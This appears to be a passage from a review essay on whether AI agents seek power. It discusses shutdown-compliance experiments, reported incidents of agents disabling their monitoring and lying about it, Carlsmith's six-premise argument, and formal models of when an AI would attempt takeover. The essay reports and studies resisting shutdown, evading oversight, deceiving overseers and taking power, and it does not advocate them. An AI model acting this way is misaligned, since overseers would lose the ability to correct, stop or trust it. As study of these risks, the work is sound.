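Many of the stated reasons were about the task. When Kimi K3 received a budget warning that included an order to stop, it wrote that it had to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. In another test, it confirmed a shutdown request but asked for a delay because it hadn't submitted its finished work. These reasons look like eagerness to finish, but they are also instrumental in the narrow sense, since Kimi K3 couldn't submit the work after stopping.

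One of the six kinds of request said the team had canceled the task and wouldn't use the changes. If models resist to complete something useful, they should resist this request least, and they did in all three sets of tasks. In the developers' sessions, they failed to comply with it 0.3% of the time, compared with 2.7% for a plain order to stop. But in those sessions they also failed to comply with an emergency order from a human overseer only 0.4% of the time, although that order didn't say the work had become useless. The wording of the order may therefore matter as much as the value of the task.

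Biyani and colleagues tested only goals given in the prompt, so their results provide little evidence about goals a model might have acquired in training, which are the subject of Krakovna and Kramar's theorem. They also measured only how models respond once a request arrives, so a model that persuaded its operators never to send one would get a perfect score.

### Incidents outside experiments

Failures also occur in ordinary use. In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing reports of its agents' misbehavior under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Four further cases involved financial, medical and government data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

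In October 2026, ABC News reported that two OpenAI agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken their safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

Escaping oversight is a standard example of a convergent instrumental goal, but an agent might also do it because it removes anything that blocks its task. Developers could test this by rerunning the agent on the same assignment with monitoring that didn't slow it down. If the agent left the monitoring alone, over-persistence or narrow instrumental reasoning would be the more likely explanation. If it still weakened the monitoring, and did so on unrelated assignments too, developers would have more reason to suspect a goal that didn't come from the task.

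## From a tendency to seek power to catastrophic risk

An agent that weakens its own monitoring to finish a task is a long way from one that permanently takes control away from people. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review two influential arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, one of which is based on power-seeking. Critics most often examine Carlsmith's version of the power-seeking argument, only part of which depends on instrumental convergence.

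### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers the following claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes would but still look attractive to deploy.
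4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, causing perhaps more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking will add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith first put the probability that all six premises are true at about 5%, and in 2022 raised it to more than 10%. *Existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2025), a shorter version, has the same premises.

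Instrumental convergence supports premises 3 and 4. If power helps with most goals, a system with a flawed goal will probably have a reason to seek power, and developers will struggle to find useful goals for which power would not help. Each premise's probability is conditional on the earlier premises, so the overall probability is their product. Halving the probabilities of premises 3 and 4 would cut an estimate of 5% to 1.25%, which is still a substantial chance of catastrophe.

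Carlsmith's version of convergence is narrower than Bostrom's because it covers only systems that plan, understand power and already misbehave in pursuit of a flawed objective. In his example, designers want an AI to supply electricity to two towns, but during certain storms it supplies only one. This could do a lot of harm, but it wouldn't threaten humanity's future unless the AI also did something like hack into other computers to improve its plans or stop engineers from taking back control. Carlsmith expects such a system to do something like this by default in at least some situations. He treats this as an empirical claim and allows for exceptions, since training might produce a system that never considers such plans.

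### How much power an agent would want, and at what cost

Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs the last of three increasingly strong claims:

- **Goal Realization:** Some things would help an agent achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** They would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

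Most people pursue money to some degree, but scruples keep nearly all of them from robbing a bank for it. Even fewer would try to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because they would fail and partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

Carlsmith answers the first of those reasons. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a check for a billion dollars. For a very capable AI, great power might be almost as easy to get. This doesn't answer Thorstad's point about scruples, because picking up the check hurts nobody, while the bank's money belongs to other people. A catastrophe requires an agent that can gain power easily and also cares too little about the people it would take that power from.

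Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be enough to make an agent disempower people. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent objects to disempowering people much less than it should. In "rapid swamping", the agent may object strongly, but it values something else so much that a feasible amount outweighs the objection. For example, an agent might value human disempowerment at −1 million and each paperclip at 1. It would refuse to take over for half a million extra paperclips but would do it for two million. A slight flaw in the agent's values would not be enough, to use Thorstad's example, if it only cared a little too much about people drinking green tea.

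Thorstad argues that no known case of misgeneralization comes close to this. That seems fair, but many of the agents in those cases had no opportunity to show such ambition. One agent, trained to harvest simulated trees where they were plentiful, learned to chop them down as fast as it could and then caused deforestation in new environments. Its behavior is little evidence of how a more capable agent would treat humanity.

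Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is also stronger than Carlsmith's argument requires. His fourth premise is about some deployed systems, not a wide range of agents, and his fifth is about their combined effect. Suppose developers independently train 100 systems that could each take over, and each has a 1% chance of being willing to try. The chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the 100 systems are instead copies of one model and all share its motives, the chance is 1%. The critic is therefore wrong to demand that most agents be dangerous, but the defender still has to justify the 1% chance assumed for each system.

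### Whether the shutdown theorems support the right premise

Thorstad also accuses Turner and colleagues of "premise shifting". On his reading, their theorems most naturally support the claim that an agent whose goals would disempower humanity will resist being shut down. That would help with Carlsmith's fifth premise, because it counters the objection that people could switch off a dangerous system. But it would not show that agents will have such goals. For example, an agent could want power, in Turner and colleagues' sense of the ability to achieve its goals, in order to save the whales.

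But Turner and colleagues' theorems also apply to agents with harmless goals. An agent that wants to save the whales can't do so once it is off, so it could come into conflict with anyone who tries to switch it off. Thorstad accepts that this would support the strongest of his three claims if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown. The theorems can't establish that they would, because the model doesn't represent people or how much an agent would do to stay on. An agent might only need to copy itself to another computer. Gallow adds that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

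### When power is nearly absolute

An agent with absolute power could make any outcome happen with certainty. Tarsney points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that no position would be better for an expected-utility maximizer, because it could then guarantee the outcome it liked best. No real agent could have quite this much power, but nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining such power than about agents choosing between two modest advantages, which often can't be ranked.

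The agent still has to consider what it might lose. Suppose a successful takeover would lead to its best outcome, worth 1, and a failed attempt to its worst, worth 0. It will try only if its chance of success is higher than the expected utility of not trying. An agent that expects 0.9 from cooperating with people needs a chance above 90%, while one that expects 0.1 needs a chance above 10%. In a world with many competing powers, like the present one, success is unlikely and the attempt requires giving something up, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may predict relatively little in such a world.

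Tarsney adds that a 50% chance of power-seeking tendencies in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. This is a good reply to the objection that the risk argument fails unless nearly all agents seek power. But the theorems assume random goals, so they don't show that the chance is 50% for a trained system. And an agent with a tendency to seek power may never find it worth trying to take over. Tarsney suggests that it would be more useful to know how often an agent would seek power when it had only a limited chance of success and a lot to lose from failure.

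### How motives and options combine

Carlsmith has since criticized his earlier treatment of convergence as "too amorphous". In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), he argues that we have to compare everything an AI cares about with everything it could do, not just check whether some part of its motivation favors power.

The AI's plans must actually guide its behavior, and it must consider plans that involve seeking power. It must also care about results far enough in the future to make use of that power. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to benefit from hacking into other computers. Carlsmith expects useful AI agents to meet these conditions, or come close, by default. He is less sure that seeking power will be the better choice for them overall, which he says depends on four attitudes:

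- **Satisfaction:** how good its best option is if it doesn't seek power.
- **Ambition:** how much it values the power it would gain.
- **Inhibition:** how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power.
- **Failure aversion:** how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt.

His example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company, with a 50% chance of success. If she succeeds, she will have to live abroad under a false identity, and if she fails, she may go to prison. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her present life and how strongly she objects to stealing, as well as how much she wants the money.

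Carlsmith doesn't assume that an AI calculates expected values, but a simple formula shows how these attitudes could interact. Let p be the chance of success, and let S, A, I and F stand for the four attitudes in the order above. The AI tries to take power if

pA − (1 − p)F − I > S.

The table assumes that A and F are both 100 and S is 10.

| Chance of success | Inhibition | Value of trying | Does the AI try? |
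|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | −20 | No |
| 99% | 20 | 78 | Yes |
| 99% | 100 | −2 | No |

Classic arguments for AI risk focus on an AI with a "decisive strategic advantage", which could take over the world easily, in many ways, and with little risk of failure. A strong inhibition could still stop it, as in the last row, but with so many options it might find a method it minded less. If it had no relevant inhibitions, even a tiny benefit could be enough reason to take over. Bostrom imagines an AI that has to make a single paperclip and takes over the world to be more certain that it has succeeded.

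Carlsmith thinks developers might block most of these methods if they could reliably give an AI inhibitions against lying, manipulation, hacking and takeover itself. They could also restrict what it can do. Societies prevent crime in both ways, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

Carlsmith also doubts that the first superintelligent AI would necessarily have a decisive advantage, because slightly weaker AIs would already exist and could help contain it. But those AIs might cooperate with it or seek power on their own. A world in which power is balanced among many actors could therefore still be dangerous for people if most of those actors were AIs. Carlsmith thinks we are probably heading for a situation in which people keep control only if AIs choose not to take it or if active efforts to restrict them succeed. *Giving AIs safe motivations* notes that relying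 on the AIs' choices is difficult because developers can't safely give an AI a real opportunity to take over to see whether it would refuse.

### When one agent's power reduces another's

An AI could gain power without taking any from people. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each would agree if another suggested something else, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Suppose instead that two friends want different toppings, neither will give way, and they toss a coin. Each has a 50% chance of getting their choice. If one of them gets the deciding vote, that person's chance rises to 100% and the other's falls to zero.

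When agents want different things and won't defer to each other, more power for one therefore means at least somewhat less for the others. Tarsney leaves open when disempowering others would be a convergent goal. A defender of the risk argument has to show both that power would be useful to an AI and that the AI's aims would conflict with people's.

An AI's deference can also hide a danger. Suppose an AI could overrule everyone but always does what people ask. People still have a great deal of power in Tarsney's sense, because they can get what they want given how the AI actually behaves. But they are vulnerable to its motives, in Carlsmith's terms, because they would lose that power if the AI stopped deferring, even if its abilities stayed the same.

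### Arguments that do not count goals

We can also argue for risk by starting with one particular goal and asking whether power would help an agent achieve it. Carlsmith describes an OpenAI experiment in which AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated room. The hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight, and the seekers for seeing them. Neither side earned anything for touching the blocks and ramps, but both learned to take control of them. We can see why this was useful without knowing how many other reward functions would have led to the same behavior. The experiment doesn't show that such behavior is hard to prevent, because the researchers weren't trying to prevent it.

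Examining a particular goal can also show that it doesn't lead to power-seeking. In a simulation of evolution by Ackley and Littman, which Carlsmith cites from a secondary source, agents could hide from predators in trees. Selection gave them an unintended attraction to trees so strong that, once past reproductive age, they starved rather than leave them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a broader argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* summarizes it, current training methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives. The world these AIs most want will have almost no value to people, and superintelligent ones will be able to take over and create it. This argument doesn't treat goals as random, but it depends on a general claim that even slightly wrong goals lead to disaster if a superintelligence pursues them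 hard enough.

Carlsmith, who wrote that essay in November 2025 shortly before taking a job at Anthropic, accepts this claim for long-term goals about outcomes. He replies that developers should instead build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seek power. An AI with strange motives might do both reliably, he argues, just as an image classifier can be reliable enough to use even though it makes mistakes no person would make. He observes that current models have mostly sought power for recognizable reasons, such as finishing a task or being helpful. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in AIs smarter than people.

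Another argument uses only a system's observed behavior. If a system has produced a certain kind of result in many complicated situations, and we have good reason to expect it to do so in a new one where that requires power, we should expect it to seek power. Carlsmith notes that this argument is less convincing if developers selected the system for getting results without visible power-seeking. The system might have learned to avoid seeking power altogether, or to avoid it only when it would have lost reward for seeking it.

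An AI could also come to value power for its own sake because power was useful during training. Carlsmith considers this a real possibility but treats it as a separate argument, because it depends on how training forms motives rather than on whether power helps with most goals.

The vacuity objection does not apply to any of these arguments. Shah showed that any behavior fits some utility function, but these arguments don't rely on that fact. Observations could contradict their claims. For example, the hide-and-seek agents could have ignored the blocks, and a system that had always got results might fail in a new situation. Carlsmith's six premises don't rely on utility maximization either, and the twitching robot doesn't make plans, which they require.

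The definition of "planning" could create a similar problem. Carlsmith predicts that a system will seek power if its planning serves a flawed objective, power would help, and the system can recognize this. He acknowledges that he tried to build something like this prediction into his definitions, and that it may not hold for systems that plan only in a weaker sense. If we called a system a planner only when it sought useful power, the prediction would be true by definition. To test it, researchers would have to identify planning in some other way, such as by whether a system can adapt a long project when conditions change, and then see whether the system seeks power when power would help.
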